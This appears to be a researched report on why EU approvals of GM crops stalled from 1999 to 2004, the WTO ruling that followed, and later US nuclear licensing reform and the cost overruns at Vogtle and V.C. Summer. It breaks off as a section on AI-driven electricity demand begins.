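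The five governments could also withhold the final consent for applications filed in their own countries, as France was already doing, but this could not have stopped most products. In 2004 the EU listed 15 pending applications under its rules on releasing GM organisms. Companies had filed one in France, one in Denmark and none in Greece, Italy or Luxembourg. The other 13 were with authorities in Spain, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Companies may have avoided filing with the most hostile governments.

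The freeze could therefore last only if the Commission did not use its power, or if other national authorities held up applications before they reached the Commission, and both happened. The American Society of International Law found that in most cases several member states kept asking applicants for more information. Many companies voluntarily agreed to meet some requirements of the planned new directive before it took effect. Once it did, they had to update their applications, and the authorities assessed them again.

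In July 1999, with more than a dozen applications pending, the Commission acknowledged that it had "a clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures", according to BioWorld. Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, sent the French government a sarcastic letter asking what it planned to do with the applications it was still sponsoring. But in June her spokesman had said that the declaration confirmed current practice, since there would be no sufficient majority for new products, although the Commission had approved Bt176 in 1996 with the support of only one government.

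The Bt176 decision probably made the Commission more reluctant to do the same again. That decision had led to national bans that the Commission could not get the governments to lift and did not dare to challenge in court. The Commission was also politically weak in the summer of 1999. All its members had resigned in March over a report on mismanagement, and Bjerregaard was in her last weeks in office.

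Von Homeyer adds that the Commission's departments for industry, trade and research favoured flexible rules, while those for the environment and consumers wanted stricter ones. After the June declarations, the Commission focused on passing the new directive quickly, hoping approvals would then restart. This was a reasonable political strategy, but it gave the five governments what they had asked for, because applications were on hold while the EU wrote new rules.

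By 2004, companies had withdrawn 13 applications under the rules on releasing GM organisms, almost as many as were still pending. Five of the pending applications had reference numbers from 1996.

### New laws and the end of the freeze

The ministers had already agreed on the main points of the new directive in June 1999. It required authorities to consider indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones, according to Meacher's answer in Hansard, *HC Deb 06 July 1999 vol 334 cc438-40W* (1999). This largely settled the old argument about adverse effects in the critics' favour.

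In 2000 the Commission tried to restart approvals before the law was ready. The environment ministers welcomed its plan but refused to lift the freeze early. BioWorld reports that the five governments now wanted rules on liability for environmental damage as well as on labelling and tracing.

The EU adopted Directive 2001/18 in March 2001, with France and Italy abstaining (European Parliament, *Genetically modified organisms GMOs*, 2001). It limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after approval. It also provided for public registers and a phase-out of certain antibiotic-resistance genes. The directive replaced the 1990 law in October 2002, but approvals did not resume.

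In March 2003 the Commission told ministers that 19 applications were under consideration, ten of them for growing crops. Several governments still insisted on waiting for the laws on GM food, labelling and tracing. Times Higher Education (2003) names Germany, France, Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria as having taken this position. Their 36 votes were enough for a blocking minority even without Denmark and Italy.

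The EU adopted two further laws in September 2003:

- Regulation 1829/2003 created a central procedure for GM food and animal feed. The European Food Safety Authority, a new EU agency, took over the risk assessments that national authorities had made first under the old food rules.
- Regulation 1830/2003 required businesses to record where GM products came from and where they went. Under the two laws, food made from a GM crop needed a label even if no modified DNA remained in it, as in refined oil. Accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient were exempt.

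These laws met the five governments' 1999 demand, but they did not produce a majority for new crops. The committee split evenly over Bt11 sweet corn, and the Council then reached no qualified majority for or against it. The Commission approved the corn by consensus on 19 May 2004, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004).

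In 2004 the Commission used a power it had already held in 1999, approving the sweet corn under the 1997 food law rather than the new one (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004*, 2004). By then it could tell critics that shoppers would know what they were buying, and it was also facing the trade complaint at the WTO. Either could have made it more willing to act, but they came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

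Syngenta then decided not to sell the sweet corn in Europe. A company director said that the approval had no financial effect on Syngenta and that the European market for GM food would take time to develop (Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all*).

### What caused the freeze

Consumer distrust was only part of the reason approvals stopped. Europeans ate GM tomato purée after the mad cow announcement, and the EU kept approving products for another two and a half years. Distrust had more effect once campaigners had given people a specific complaint, such as the unlabelled soybeans, and governments had begun to treat approvals as a political risk. Tiberghien and Papic (2006) attribute the change between 1997 and 1999 to a combination of campaigning, public concern, political uncertainty and a few key governments.

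France was probably the most important of those governments. It had sponsored Bt176 and had been the only country to vote for it in the Council. When it changed sides, it gave the opponents ten votes and also withheld consent for crops that had already passed.

Most large retailers acted too late to have started the freeze. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients in 1998, but its main competitors did so in 1999, after the last approval. Their decisions made the freeze easier to maintain, because a company had less to gain from an approval if supermarkets would not stock the product. This applied less to animal feed, because European farmers went on buying GM soya and supermarkets did not have to label meat and milk from animals that ate it.

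Protectionism is a weak explanation for why governments wanted the freeze, though it may have made the freeze easier for some of them to accept. USTR's *First Submission of the United States* (2004) argued that the freeze amounted to a disguised restriction on trade. The freeze did keep out most American maize, which helped European maize growers. But it also stopped European companies and farmers from using new crops. Of the 15 applications still pending in 2004, the German company Bayer had five, and Syngenta and the Swedish company Amylogene had one each. A government that simply wanted to protect its farmers would also have had little reason to delay a crop such as Amylogene's starch potato.

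Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, argues that the EU and the United States developed different approaches to regulating the risks of GM crops. This difference helps explain why Europe had a separate approval system that governments could obstruct. But that system had existed since 1990, so it cannot explain why approvals stopped in 1998.

The voting rules have the same limitation, since the EU had approved GM products for years under them. They better explain how long the freeze lasted. A minority of governments could withhold support with little consequence to themselves, leaving the Commission to take the blame alone for an unpopular decision, so it preferred to wait from 1999 until 2004.

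## The WTO ruling and EU approvals since the freeze, 2003–2026

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of GM crops, complained to the WTO about the EU's general halt in approvals, its delays for individual products, and national bans on crops that the EU had already approved. The dispute was about whether the EU was applying its own approval law, which the three countries did not challenge. WTO members set up a panel that August, and its 1,087-page report came out in September 2006.

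### Proving an undeclared moratorium

The EU first argued that the complaints did not identify anything the panel could judge. The panel's report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), summarises the argument. If "suspension" meant an action, the complaining countries had to say which decision had suspended approvals, and they had not. If it meant inaction, it was the same as failing to process applications, which they had listed as a separate complaint. The panel ruled in April 2004 that the complaints were specific enough to go ahead.

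The WTO panel still had to establish that a moratorium existed. A long period without approvals did not prove it, because each application might have been delayed for a different reason. The panel took a moratorium to mean a deliberate, temporary suspension (Shaffer 2009, *A Structural Theory of WTO Dispute Settlement*), so it needed evidence of intention.

Some of that evidence came from statements and documents by the Commission, the Council, the European Parliament and national governments. The panel relied heavily on the June 1999 declaration by five governments that wanted approvals suspended, and its report uses the term "Group of Five" 401 times. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner during most of the freeze, had described the moratorium as a situation where "we just simply decline to take a decision".

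The panel also reconstructed the history of 27 applications from the files, in almost 200 pages and a 54-page table, and found that the Commission or a national authority had taken no action for years. The declarations might have been political talk and the delays might have had innocent explanations, but together they made a much stronger case, because governments had announced that they would try to stop approvals and approvals had stopped.

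On this evidence, the panel found that a general de facto moratorium lasted from June 1999 to August 2003. The end date is simply the month WTO members set up the panel.

### Why the moratorium was not a safety measure

The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures lets countries set strict rules to protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests, diseases and toxins, but requires them to base those rules on a scientific risk assessment. The United States argued that the moratorium had no such basis. It said the EU had produced no risk assessment for 14 of the delayed products, and that the assessments of another 14 had found no evidence of risk.

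The panel avoided the question. It accepted that the EU's approval law was a safety measure, because the law kept GM crops off the market until the authorities had checked them. But it treated the moratorium as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, which made applicants wait longer without adding any requirement. The duty to assess risks therefore did not apply to the moratorium, but a separate duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay did.

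Sungjoon Cho, a trade lawyer, questions this distinction in ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. He argues that the moratorium was a way of applying the approval law, so the panel could have treated it as a safety measure too. The panel would then have had to examine the science. Shaffer thinks it preferred to leave the science to the EU because the panel's authority to judge it was open to challenge.

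The agreement does not set a time limit for approvals. The panel cared more about the reason for a delay than about its length, according to Oliva and Zarrilli's *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (2007), a note for the United Nations' trade and development body. For example, one application for a GM potato had been pending for more than seven years, but the panel did not find enough proof that the delay was undue.

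The panel rejected the EU's two general excuses. The EU said it had been waiting for better laws on labelling and tracing. The panel replied that the EU could have approved products and made labelling and tracing a condition of each approval. The EU also said the science was still developing. The panel agreed that regulators could take the time they reasonably needed, but it would not let them postpone a decision indefinitely because the evidence was incomplete.

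It found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products. Shaffer lists who had caused it:

| Responsible authority | Products delayed |
|---|---|
| Commission, which did not send a draft decision to the committee of national representatives | 7 |
| Commission, which did not call a committee meeting | 3 |
| Spain | 5 |
| Netherlands | 5 |
| Belgium | 2 |
| France | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** |

Of the five governments that had called for a suspension, only France appears in the table, for the two crops whose final consent it had withheld. Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium had promised only to be cautious in June 1999, but they caused half of the delays. Their officials may have seen little point in finishing work on crops that the five governments would block.

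The panel was harder on governments that had openly banned approved crops. Because a ban is a safety measure, each of the nine national bans needed a risk assessment, and none had an adequate one. The agreement allows provisional measures when there is too little evidence for an assessment, but the panel found the evidence sufficient because the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops. The panel declined to decide whether international law includes a general precautionary principle, which would let governments act against a serious risk before they have scientific certainty.

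A government that banned a crop therefore had to defend the science behind the ban, while the EU had to defend only its delay. If the EU had formally rejected the pending applications, it would probably have faced the same demand for risk assessments and had trouble meeting it.

### What the ruling changed

The Commission called the ruling obsolete. By then, the EU had decided on 10 applications since the complaint and was reviewing more than 30 others, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*.

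According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the panel accepted in its interim report of February 2006 that the moratorium had ended with the approval of Bt11 sweet corn in 2004, and it recommended no further action on it. The complaining countries objected, and in its final report the panel told the EU to correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Shaffer reports that people in Washington valued this wording because it helped the United States press for more approvals. The EU had resumed approving GM crops for import, but by 2008 it had still approved no new ones for growing.

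No party appealed the ruling. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that the EU had until January 2008 to comply with the ruling in the US case. Six days after the deadline, the United States asked for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions. The EU objected, which sent the request to arbitration, but the two sides suspended the arbitration in February. That month, the EU told other WTO members that technical talks were making good progress (WTO (2008)). Canada settled its case in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks. USTR still lists the US case as pending.

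Approvals resumed more than two years before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have restarted them, though the complaint may have helped. The ruling also did not stop national bans. Environment ministers had voted by a qualified majority in 2005 to keep eight of them. In 2008, France banned the only GM maize its farmers were growing, and Germany did the same in 2009.

Shaffer expected the ruling to help the Commission and seed companies challenge bans in European courts. Companies won such a case in France in 2011, when the highest administrative court annulled the ban, but the government imposed a new one the following year.

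### Imports approved without a majority

From 2004 the Commission approved imports without the governments' agreement. The committee of national representatives did not reach a qualified majority. The ministers usually didn't either, nor did the appeal committee of national officials that later replaced them in the process. In 2015 the Commission reported that it had issued all its authorisations under the 2003 food law without a supporting vote from the governments. By then the EU had authorised 58 GM products for food and feed.

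Governments had little reason to vote differently, because their livestock farmers still got imported feed and the Commission took the criticism. *EU environmental groups accuse EC of double standard on GM issue*, from just-food, reports that Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth attacked the Commission for pushing through seven GM foods in two years while defending European caution at the WTO.

### One maize in Europe's fields

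The Commission was much less willing to approve crops for growing. The main GM crop on European farms was MON810, an insect-resistant maize from the US company Monsanto that the EU had approved in 1998, before the freeze. Seed companies bred the modification into maize suited to different regions, and after the freeze the Commission allowed 31 of Monsanto's varieties onto the market. Farmers could therefore plant more GM maize without the EU approving any new GM crop.

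In 2006, farmers in six EU countries grew the maize on about 68,500 hectares, of which 60,000 were in Spain. Oliva and Zarrilli report that the area in the other five countries had risen from about 1,500 hectares to 8,500 in a year. Bans in France and Germany then ended planting there, and since 2017 farmers have grown the maize commercially only in Spain and Portugal.

In 2010 the Commission approved one more crop for growing, the starch potato that Amylogene had submitted in 1996. The German company BASF had taken over the application and called the potato Amflora. Few farmers planted it, and BASF withdrew it from the European market in 2012. In 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had not consulted the governments again after receiving a new scientific opinion.

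The application for maize 1507 shows how far the Commission would go to avoid a decision. The US company Pioneer applied in Spain in 2001 to have this insect-resistant maize approved for growing, and the EU's food safety agency gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In February 2009 the committee of national representatives voted but did not reach a qualified majority. The Commission was then required to send a proposal to the Council but did not. Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 the General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act.

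Pioneer's victory in court forced the Commission to take the next step in the procedure, and it sent its proposal within weeks. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 governments opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. The opponents had 210 of the 352 votes, but they needed 260 to reject the proposal. The Commission was therefore supposed to approve the maize, but again it did nothing. It put the maize to another vote in 2017, which also produced no qualified majority, and still did not approve it.

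The EU then tried to end the deadlock by letting governments opt out. Under a directive of March 2015, a government can keep an approved GM crop out of its fields for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. It no longer has to claim that the crop is dangerous, as it did under the safeguard clause. It can ask the company to exclude its territory from the approval, or it can impose its own restriction. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions had asked for exclusions, and the companies did not contest them.

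The EU has approved no new GM crop for cultivation since it began letting national governments opt out of growing them. Supporters of the opt-out had hoped that governments would stop blocking crops for others once they could keep them out of their own fields. But a government that opts out still votes on the approval, and its voters may dislike the crop wherever it grows.

The Commission also proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and feed. Other WTO members objected in July 2015 that governments could use it to ban products without justification, according to Engineering News' *WTO's SPS committee hears record number of trade concerns*. The European Parliament rejected the proposal that October.

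### Effects on research, trade and planting

GM research in Europe fell sharply during the freeze. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2003 that notifications of GM field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. In its survey, 61% of the companies that replied had cancelled GM research projects. They mainly blamed unclear rules and doubts about whether consumers would accept the products, so the freeze was probably not the only cause.

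Field trials recovered to roughly a hundred a year in the late 2000s and then fell again. The freeze was over by then, and companies had new reasons to give up. In 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States. In 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

The cost of an approval was one of those reasons. The studies that the EU requires often cost several tens of millions of euros, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, which in effect limits the market to large multinational companies. The chance of failure makes this worse. A company that pays C for an application and has a chance p of approval breaks even on average only if

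Profit from an approved crop = C / p

Suppose, for illustration, that an application costs €30 million. To break even on average, an approved crop would have to earn €60 million before that cost if the chance of approval is 50%, and €300 million if the chance is 10%. Few crops for the European market could earn €300 million, particularly after 17 countries had opted out.

The freeze clearly reduced American maize exports to the EU. Exporters often mixed varieties in one shipment, so a few unapproved ones could keep out the whole cargo. US industry groups put their losses at about $300 million a year since 1998, though they had an interest in a high figure.

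Soya imports continued because the EU had approved the main GM variety before the freeze. In 2015 the Commission estimated that the EU needed the equivalent of more than 36 million tonnes of soybeans a year and grew only 1.4 million. Most of the rest came from countries where nearly all soya was genetically modified. This dependence helps explain why the Commission was more willing to approve GM crops for import than for growing. A shortage of animal feed would have hurt farmers across the EU, but few of them were demanding new GM seeds.

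Farmers elsewhere did not wait for Europe. The world's GM crop area grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004 and 102 million in 2006. These figures come from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. Oliva and Zarrilli give its breakdown for 2006:

| Country or group | GM crops in 2006 (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| United States | 54.6 |
| Argentina | 18.0 |
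| Brazil | 11.5 |
| Canada | 6.1 |
| India | 3.8 |
| China | 3.5 |
| Six EU countries together | about 0.07 |
| **World** | **102** |

By 2019 the world total had reached about 190 million hectares of GM crops. EU farmers planted a little over 100,000 hectares, less than a tenth of one per cent of that total.

The total area of GM crops nearly tripled during the freeze, so European policy did not stop them from spreading worldwide, but it may have influenced which crops spread. The United States told the panel that the moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops. Shaffer considers the fear of losing rich export markets arguably the most important obstacle to GM farming in poorer countries. In 2006 all of the GM area in India and China was planted with cotton, which depends less on European food buyers. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, partly because North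 American farmers feared that Europe and Japan would refuse it.

The freeze explains the lost maize exports and part of the early fall in research. But the Commission could have approved new GM crops at any time after 2004, so the freeze cannot explain why European farmers still had none 20 years later. The later bans, the cost of applications and the Commission's refusal to overrule governments on growing did more to keep new crops out of Europe's fields.

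### Gene-edited plants

Most older GM crops contain a gene from another species. Newer tools such as CRISPR, described in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving foreign DNA behind. Regnault-Roger and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,000 studies on 72 plant species. In about 92% of the reported cases, researchers made small changes that usually switch off an existing gene. Ordinary tests generally can't distinguish such a change from a natural mutation.

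In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants are genetically modified organisms under the 2001 directive. The directive exempts plants bred with older methods, such as irradiating seeds to cause random mutations, because these methods have a long safety record. The Court held that the exemption did not cover newer techniques. Companies therefore needed a full GM approval to grow an edited crop in Europe, even if the change could have occurred naturally. Meanwhile, the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines had together cleared about ten edited varieties for sale.

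On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants that are equivalent to conventional ones under the regulation's criteria fall into category 1 and go through a simplified procedure, while those in category 2 remain under the GM rules, with some adjustments. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example of what the techniques can produce. Companies can patent edited plants, but the regulation includes safeguards meant to keep them affordable for farmers.

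Under the old rules, governments vote on every GM crop, and earlier crops got stuck at that step. The reform removes the vote for category 1 plants. The regulation itself needed a qualified majority in the Council only once, so a minority of governments can no longer hold up each new category 1 plant the way the five governments held up GM crops in 1999.

The easier route excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides, the most common traits in older GM crops. Organic farmers can't use edited plants in either category. Crops with genes from other species, such as maize 1507, still need full GM approval, and the EU has not created an easier route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

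## The new US licence and the Vogtle and V.C. Summer projects, 1989–2024

In 1989 the NRC introduced the combined licence, which removed a step that could hold up a project, as the EU did much later by dropping its vote on some gene-edited plants. The outcome is a rough test of whether the two-step licence and its late hearings had caused the halt in US orders. If they had, utilities should have started ordering again once they could avoid both.

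Some people expected that. In its Federal Register introduction to the new rule, the NRC reported that commenters had called licensing "the reason" for "the loss of the nuclear option". The NRC itself hoped only that somebody would eventually use the rule.

### The combined licence

The NRC wanted to settle disputes before construction instead of adding requirements to half-built plants. The D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) describes the three approvals it created:

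- **Design certification:** the NRC approves a manufacturer's standard design for 15 years, after public comment. Any utility can then use the design without arguing about its safety again.
- **Early site permit:** the NRC approves a site for up to 20 years, before anyone has decided to build there.
- **Combined licence:** the NRC approves construction and operation together. If the company uses a certified design on an approved site, the hearing on these matters covers only whether the two fit together.

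The combined licence also lists inspections and tests, each with a criterion that the finished plant must meet. The company carries them out and may load fuel once the NRC confirms that the plant has met every criterion. Opponents can get a formal hearing at this stage only by presenting evidence that the plant has not met one of the criteria. Under such rules, Seabrook's opponents would have had to argue about evacuation before the company built the reactor.

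An anti-nuclear group challenged the system in court. In 1990, a panel of judges struck down the limits on late hearings, but the full court upheld them two years later. Three dissenting judges would have required a hearing on new safety information before start-up.

By 1997 the NRC had also certified a General Electric design, but no utility applied for a combined licence until 2007, 18 years after the reform.

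### Subsidies and advance charges

Utilities became interested in reactors again when gas became expensive. Their switch to gas plants had helped to quadruple the price of gas, according to the World Nuclear Association. Many utilities also expected Congress to limit carbon emissions, which would have made coal and gas power more expensive.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added large subsidies, which the Congressional Research Service describes in detail:

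- A tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for a reactor's first eight years, worth up to $1 billion for a 1,000-megawatt plant. The full credit was available for only 6,000 megawatts of new capacity.
- Federal guarantees for loans covering up to 80% of construction costs. Congress set aside $18.5 billion for reactors, enough for two or three. Ten projects asked for a total of $93.2 billion.
- Insurance against delays caused by regulators or lawsuits. The government would pay up to $500 million for each of the first two reactors and up to $250 million for each of the next four.

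The insurance covered the risk the industry blamed for its earlier overruns. By October 2009 no company had signed an agreement, mainly because the White House budget office had not approved the premiums. The Department of Energy also paid up to half the cost of some early licence applications.

Georgia and South Carolina let utilities charge customers for a reactor's financing during construction. Georgia Power therefore cut the estimate for its 45.7% share of the new Vogtle reactors from $6.4 billion to $6.1 billion.

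### Twenty-eight reactors planned, two finished

The NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* lists 18 applications from 2007 to 2009, covering 28 reactors.

| Stage reached | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Company applied for a combined licence | 28 |
| NRC issued the licence | 14 |
| Construction began | 4 |
| Reactor entered service | 2 |

The NRC did not refuse any of these applications. Companies withdrew their plans for ten reactors and suspended those for four more. They never started building ten of the 14 reactors that the NRC licensed. Six of those ten still have valid licences, according to the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, so their owners could build them.

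The main reason they did not was that the case for building had weakened. New drilling techniques made shale gas cheap, and gas prices stayed low from about 2010. The World Nuclear Association thinks the gas price would have to return to about $8 per million British thermal units before companies in competitive electricity markets regained confidence in reactors. Americans also used no more electricity in 2017 than in 2007, and Congress never passed the expected limits on carbon emissions.

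The financial crisis of 2008 also made borrowing harder. Early in 2009 the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, thought the credit crunch might lead some applicants to postpone spending. One company suspended two applications that January, and others gave up or delayed their plans within months. By then a new reactor was expected to cost between $5 billion and $10 billion, and a company could not be sure of recovering the money.

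All four reactors that began construction were in Georgia and South Carolina, where state regulators still set prices and customers were already paying for the financing. In states with competitive markets, shareholders would have borne any cost overruns. This suggests that protection from financial risk mattered more to builders than the new licence did, though four reactors at two sites are a small sample.

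Supporters of the licensing explanation can reply that the new process was slow too. Vogtle's licence took just under four years. The NRC's *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications* shows that the Lee plant in South Carolina waited nine years and North Anna in Virginia nine and a half, by which time gas was cheap. But the companies were partly responsible for the delays. Many had applied before the NRC had certified their chosen design, which defeated much of the purpose of the reform, and North Anna's owner spent part of the time looking for a different reactor.

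The failed revival is good evidence that the two-step licence was not the main obstacle by the 2000s. It is weaker evidence about the 1970s, because other obstacles had appeared since then. Gas was cheaper, and American companies had not started a new reactor for decades. The reform also changed the order of decisions but kept the safety requirements, including those added after Three Mile Island, so its results could not show whether those requirements made reactors too expensive.

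### Building from an unfinished design

In 2008 the owners of Vogtle, in Georgia, and V.C. Summer, in South Carolina, each signed a contract for two AP1000s, Westinghouse-designed reactors of about 1,100 megawatts. Factories would make large sections of the plant, called modules, and workers would assemble them on site. Westinghouse hoped this would shorten construction to 36 months.

The first estimate for Vogtle was $14 billion, and its owners planned to finish the reactors in 2016 and 2017. V.C. Summer's owners expected to pay about $9.8 billion. The NRC licensed both projects early in 2012, and construction began in 2013.

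The NRC had certified the AP1000 design after approving the features that mattered for safety, but much of the detailed engineering remained to be done, and there was no complete set of construction drawings. ENR's *Project Undeliverable* reports that Westinghouse never finished the design for V.C. Summer. A factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, was unprepared to make the modules and shipped important ones only partly built, so workers in South Carolina had to finish them.

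In 2015 V.C. Summer's owners hired the engineering company Bechtel to find out what was wrong. Bechtel found that the schedules did not reflect the real state of the project, the companies were not coordinating their management, and the detailed design was still incomplete, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*. Builders often received drawings for things they could not build. Bechtel also concluded that the modules, which were supposed to speed up the project, had slowed it down (RT Specialty's *Secret Bechtel Report Details 'Significant' Problems at V.C. Summer Nuclear Project*).

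Westinghouse had agreed to limit what the owners would pay, much as it had with its fixed-price plants of the 1960s, and again lost heavily. Its parent company, Toshiba, set aside $8.9 billion for the four reactors. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners had to decide whether to finish the reactors at their own expense.

### Why South Carolina stopped and Georgia continued

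Both projects were about two-thirds complete when V.C. Summer's owners abandoned theirs on 31 July 2017. Patel reports that they had spent about $9 billion and estimated that the total could reach $24 billion. Finishing the plant would have cost up to another $15 billion, or about $6,800 per kilowatt, several times the price of a new gas plant.

Toshiba had offered $2.2 billion towards finishing the reactors, but the owners said this was not enough (Industrial Info, 2017). One owner calculated that stopping would save customers almost $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Two Half-Finished Nuclear Reactors Scrapped as Costs Balloon* (2017). State law also let the private owner, South Carolina Electric & Gas, ask to recover the cost of an abandoned plant from its customers, which made stopping less risky for shareholders.

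Vogtle's owners had more help than V.C. Summer's. Toshiba agreed to pay them $3.68 billion, and the federal government, which had already guaranteed $8.3 billion of their loans, offered in September 2017 to guarantee another $3.7 billion. Georgia Power's parent company had a subsidiary that ran nuclear plants and could take over the project, with Bechtel managing daily construction. Georgia's utility commission unanimously approved finishing the reactors in December 2017.

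The commission approved a plan that proved far too optimistic. Georgia Power expected to start the two reactors in November 2021 and November 2022. They entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, each more than ten years after its construction began. The project's estimated cost had passed $30 billion by May 2022, more than twice the first estimate.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | V.C. Summer 2 and 3 |
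|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $14 billion | about $9.8 billion |
| Last estimate of total cost | more than $30 billion | up to $24 billion |
| Federal loan guarantees | $12 billion | none |
| Outcome | both reactors in service by April 2024 | abandoned in July 2017 |

Customers bore much of the cost in both states. South Carolina Electric & Gas had raised its prices repeatedly since 2009, and customers had paid more than $2 billion for the project's financing by the time it stopped (The Sacramento Bee's *legislators review once secret report on nuclear project* (2017)). In December 2018 state regulators decided that customers would pay another $2.3 billion, according to Brown and Moore (2018). Dominion Energy took over the utility's parent company, SCANA, and gave up its claim to most of the remaining cost.

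Regulators also found that the utility had acted imprudently from March 2015 by withholding information that might have led them to stop the project earlier (ENR's *PSC Finds S.C. Utility Withheld Information About Failed Nuke Project*). In 2021 a court sent SCANA's former chief executive, Kevin Marsh, to prison. The other owner, state-owned Santee Cooper, was left with about $4 billion of construction costs and two unfinished reactors, which it began trying to revive in 2025.

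Georgia's customers at least got two working reactors. But Georgia Power's basic household rates rose 23.7% in May 2024, according to *Plant Vogtle*, a report by critics of the project.

### The case that licensing caused the overruns

The combined licence protected a utility from late hearings by fixing much of the design before construction. If the builder then needed to change something the licence covered, it often had to ask the NRC first. Because the NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation, some changes also required an exemption from that regulation.

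*10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), a review by NRC staff, counts 195 requests to amend Vogtle's licences. More than half also needed an exemption. The average review grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. Managers then set a target of 180 days for most requests.

Some of these changes had little to do with safety:

- The owner needed an amendment to edit the bibliography of a document, because the NRC had put the whole document under its control.
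- A test in the licence specified nitrogen. Compressed air would have worked just as well and was available sooner, but using it required an amendment and an exemption.
- One batch of protective coating had a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, when the licence required at least 100. Engineers had to write an analysis to show that it was acceptable.

The builder waited until March 2013 to pour the first foundation while the NRC considered a request to amend the licence to allow stronger concrete, which would avoid further changes to the steel reinforcement. Workers had spent ten million hours at the site by then.

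The industry blames the NRC for earlier delays too. In *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned*, a presentation for the industry's main lobby group, Nichol (2022) counts 11 months of delay in approving the design and eight in issuing the licence. Westinghouse also had to redesign the reactor to withstand an aircraft impact.

### The case that management and lost skills mattered more

Nist and Lopez-Santiago concluded that the NRC had not delayed construction unnecessarily. The NRC usually approved amendments by the date the owner had requested, and a builder could sometimes go ahead before the review was complete if it accepted the risk of having to undo the work. But this was the NRC's assessment of itself, and meeting the requested dates does not prove that the reviews caused no delay, because an owner that knew a review would take six months would have chosen a date that allowed for it.

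The NRC performed more convincingly at the end of construction. The owner reported on 29 July 2022 that Vogtle 3 had passed all its checks, and the NRC allowed it to load fuel five days later. For Vogtle 4, the wait was eight days. The reform had therefore solved the problem of finished reactors standing idle.

Vogtle 3 still took almost another year to enter commercial operation, mainly because of technical problems. Pipes vibrated, a valve dripped, and the reactor's cooling pumps did not produce the expected flow. Vogtle 4 had the same design and regulator, but its builders had learned from Vogtle 3, so they had to redo less work and the reactor needed fewer inspections. This suggests that inexperience had made Vogtle 3 more expensive.

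Reactors built under other licensing systems also ran over budget or behind schedule. The TVA finished Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee under its old construction permit, and the cost rose from $2.5 billion to $4.7 billion. Flamanville 3 in France, which had no combined licence, was even further behind schedule than Vogtle.

### How much of the overrun licensing can explain

If Nichol's two delays did not overlap, they add up to 19 months, less than a quarter of the roughly seven years by which Vogtle 3 was late. Georgia Power estimated in 2015 that each month of delay cost about $40 million. If that figure covered only its own share, each month cost the whole project about $88 million, and the two delays directly cost roughly $1.7 billion.

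That is about a tenth of the overrun of more than $16 billion. The estimate is probably too high, because both delays came before construction, when delay costs less. The NRC also billed the project for about 320,000 hours, but even at $300 an hour that would come to less than $100 million.

The calculation leaves out the time builders lost waiting for amendments, which nobody seems to have measured, and the cost of proving that every piece of work met nuclear standards. These strict rules made poor management more expensive. NRIC's *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024) explains that if workers did not document a task promptly, others might have to check the work again or redo it, and sometimes they could no longer reach it.

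Licensing probably caused a modest part of the overruns on its own and a larger part in combination with the unfinished design. A builder with complete, tested drawings would have needed far fewer of the 195 amendments. A more flexible licence would have sped up the remaining changes, but it would not have repaired the modules, corrected the schedules or kept Westinghouse solvent. The next builder of an AP1000 should at least have fewer changes to request, because the NRC included lessons from Vogtle when it renewed the design's certification in October 2026.

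## Data-centre demand and the attempt to restart US reactor building, 2024–2026

When Vogtle 4 entered service in April 2024, nobody in the United States was building another commercial reactor. By December 2026, one was under construction in Wyoming, the NRC had approved two more projects, and the federal government had offered loans towards ten large reactors. Investors and utilities regained interest mainly because technology companies needed much more electricity for AI.

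### Buyers with long contracts

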